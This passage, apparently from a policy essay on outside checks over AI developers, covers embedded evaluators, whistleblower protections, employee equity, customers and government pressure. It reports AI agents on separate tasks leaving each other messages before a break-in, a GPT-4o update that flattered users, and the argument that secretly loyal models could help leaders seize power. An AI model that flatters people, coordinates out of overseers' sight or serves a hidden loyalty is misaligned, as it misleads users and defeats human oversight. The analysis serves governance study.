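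The Hugging Face attack shows why independent evaluators could help. Not For Private Gain reports that an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but didn't understand what it meant. An evaluator whose only job was to look for such behaviour might have raised the alarm two months before the attack. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and similar groups have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A person with no stake in the launch date would be a useful addition to that monitoring.

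But the company's leaders invited the evaluators and can presumably dismiss them. The pledge will become a real check when a company names the evaluators and signs a contract that lets them warn a regulator without the company's permission. The company should also have to explain publicly if it ends their access. OpenAI commissioned and published an independent report after the Hugging Face attack, which shows that it will sometimes accept outside scrutiny. By then, however, Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

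### Employees who know too much and own too much

Employees often learn of a danger before anyone else. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also let these employees report such a danger anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and tell the directors about the reports every quarter. This gives the board a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

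An engineer in another job may not have this protection. Other whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous release may be legal. Federal securities law can help if the company has lied to investors. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million.

Employees can also speak out together, as they did in a July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. Employees can use a letter to tell the public that people who build the technology are worried, but the company's leaders are free to ignore it. Amodei called for a slower pace two months later, though the letter may not have persuaded him. Employees have more power when they are ready to leave, as OpenAI's staff were in 2023, when they used that power to bring back the chief executive.

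Employees who own shares have a financial reason to side with the company's leaders. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of stock and expects a safety delay to reduce its value by 10%. The delay would cost that employee $500,000, while the benefit would be spread across the public. An employee who cares about safety may still support the delay.

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had earned. OpenAI dropped the threat to their equity after it became public. A reviewer should therefore read the exit agreements and the stock plan, including any clause that lets the company cancel shares or exclude someone from a sale.

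A public listing may make staff more independent. Employees can then sell their shares without the company's permission, and a person with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign. Staff are most dependent on the company while their shares are valuable on paper but hard to sell.

### Customers, lenders, insurers and government buyers

Complaints from users led OpenAI to withdraw an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025, within days of its release. Users said the new version flattered them and praised even terrible ideas. The withdrawal improved safety, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can encourage a person who is deluded or about to do something dangerous.

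The same customers had helped to cause the problem. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery. It had also released the update after users in a trial liked it, although the model's behaviour seemed slightly off to some expert testers. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and paying customers who missed the old one persuaded the company to bring it back. Customers can act quickly and without the leaders' consent, but they ask for what they like and can't see risks that fall on other people.

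A lender or insurer has more reason to look for hidden risks, since it may lose money because of them. A lender could require regular security reports and demand early repayment if the company stopped providing them. An insurer could charge less to a developer that lets outsiders test its models. Neither has much influence over a company with plenty of cash, and an insurer that excludes AI accidents from its policies has no reason to inspect a developer's safeguards against them.

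Governments are powerful customers, but their demands don't always make AI safer. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. A company with weaker leaders or a greater need for the contract might have given in.

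### Comparing the checks

The table applies the four questions to each check. "Before harm" means the check can work before the first accident as well as prevent the next one.

| Check | Sees inside? | Can compel a change? | Before harm? | Needs leaders' consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, charity law | Partly, through reports and subpoenas | Yes, through a court; OpenAI only | Yes, if warned | No |
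| Attorney general, general law | Partly, and slowly | Yes, through a court | Rarely | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on demand | Yes, within the EU market | Possible, but it doesn't approve releases | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Summaries and incident reports | Fines, but no power to stop a release | Rarely | No, but companies write their own safety plans |
| Compulsory platform audit | Yes, within its subject | The regulator can act on it | Sometimes | No |
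| White House accord | Depends on the auditor's contract | No | Possible | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if the company gives full access | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff | Yes | Only by threatening to leave | Yes | No, but shares and contracts discourage it |
| Customers, lenders and insurers | Usually little | Only by withholding money | Lenders and insurers can | No |
| Government as a buyer | What the contract allows | Only by withholding business | Yes | No |

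People such as evaluators and staff are best placed to see a danger early, but they can't order the company to stop. Officials who can order it usually find out late. The most useful reform would let evaluators and employees take test results straight to an official with the power to delay a release. In OpenAI's case, that official might have heard about the agents' messages in May.

### When control of AI becomes political power

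An official who can halt a model can also misuse that power. The Hershey case shows how an election can influence an attorney general, and the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows a government pressing a company to remove restrictions. A president could threaten an unfriendly company with an investigation and be lenient with a friendly one. Officials should therefore have to give their reasons in writing, base an order on evidence a court can review, and let it expire unless they renew it. But if the state has to win in court before an order takes effect, a dangerous release may go ahead in the meantime. A short emergency order with a quick hearing would be a sensible compromise.

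Leaving the decision to company leaders also carries a political risk. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a few people, including the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. People who try to take power illegally have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who could stop them if enough refused. AI systems that do this work would remove that obstacle.

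They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that leader. A company's leaders could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass this loyalty on to later models it helps build, including some that a government uses in its army. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons before anyone else could respond.

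The argument is about future systems and depends on several things going wrong together. The company would need a large lead over its rivals, and governments would have to trust its systems with important work or fail to notice what it was doing. Close competition makes the third route harder. Nothing in the record of SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta shows that their leaders are planning this.

Still, the checks above that rely on staff would weaken if AI systems did most of the work at a future developer. Its leaders would have less to fear from a mass resignation like the one OpenAI's staff threatened, and fewer employees would be in a position to notice wrongdoing.

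A head of state could use AI to seize power in the same ways, so moving control from a company to a government wouldn't be enough. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules against helping anyone take power illegally, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful capabilities so that no single group has sole access. A director can start now by asking who may instruct the company's most capable internal model, whether the chief executive can bypass its safeguards, and who outside the chief executive's control reads the logs.
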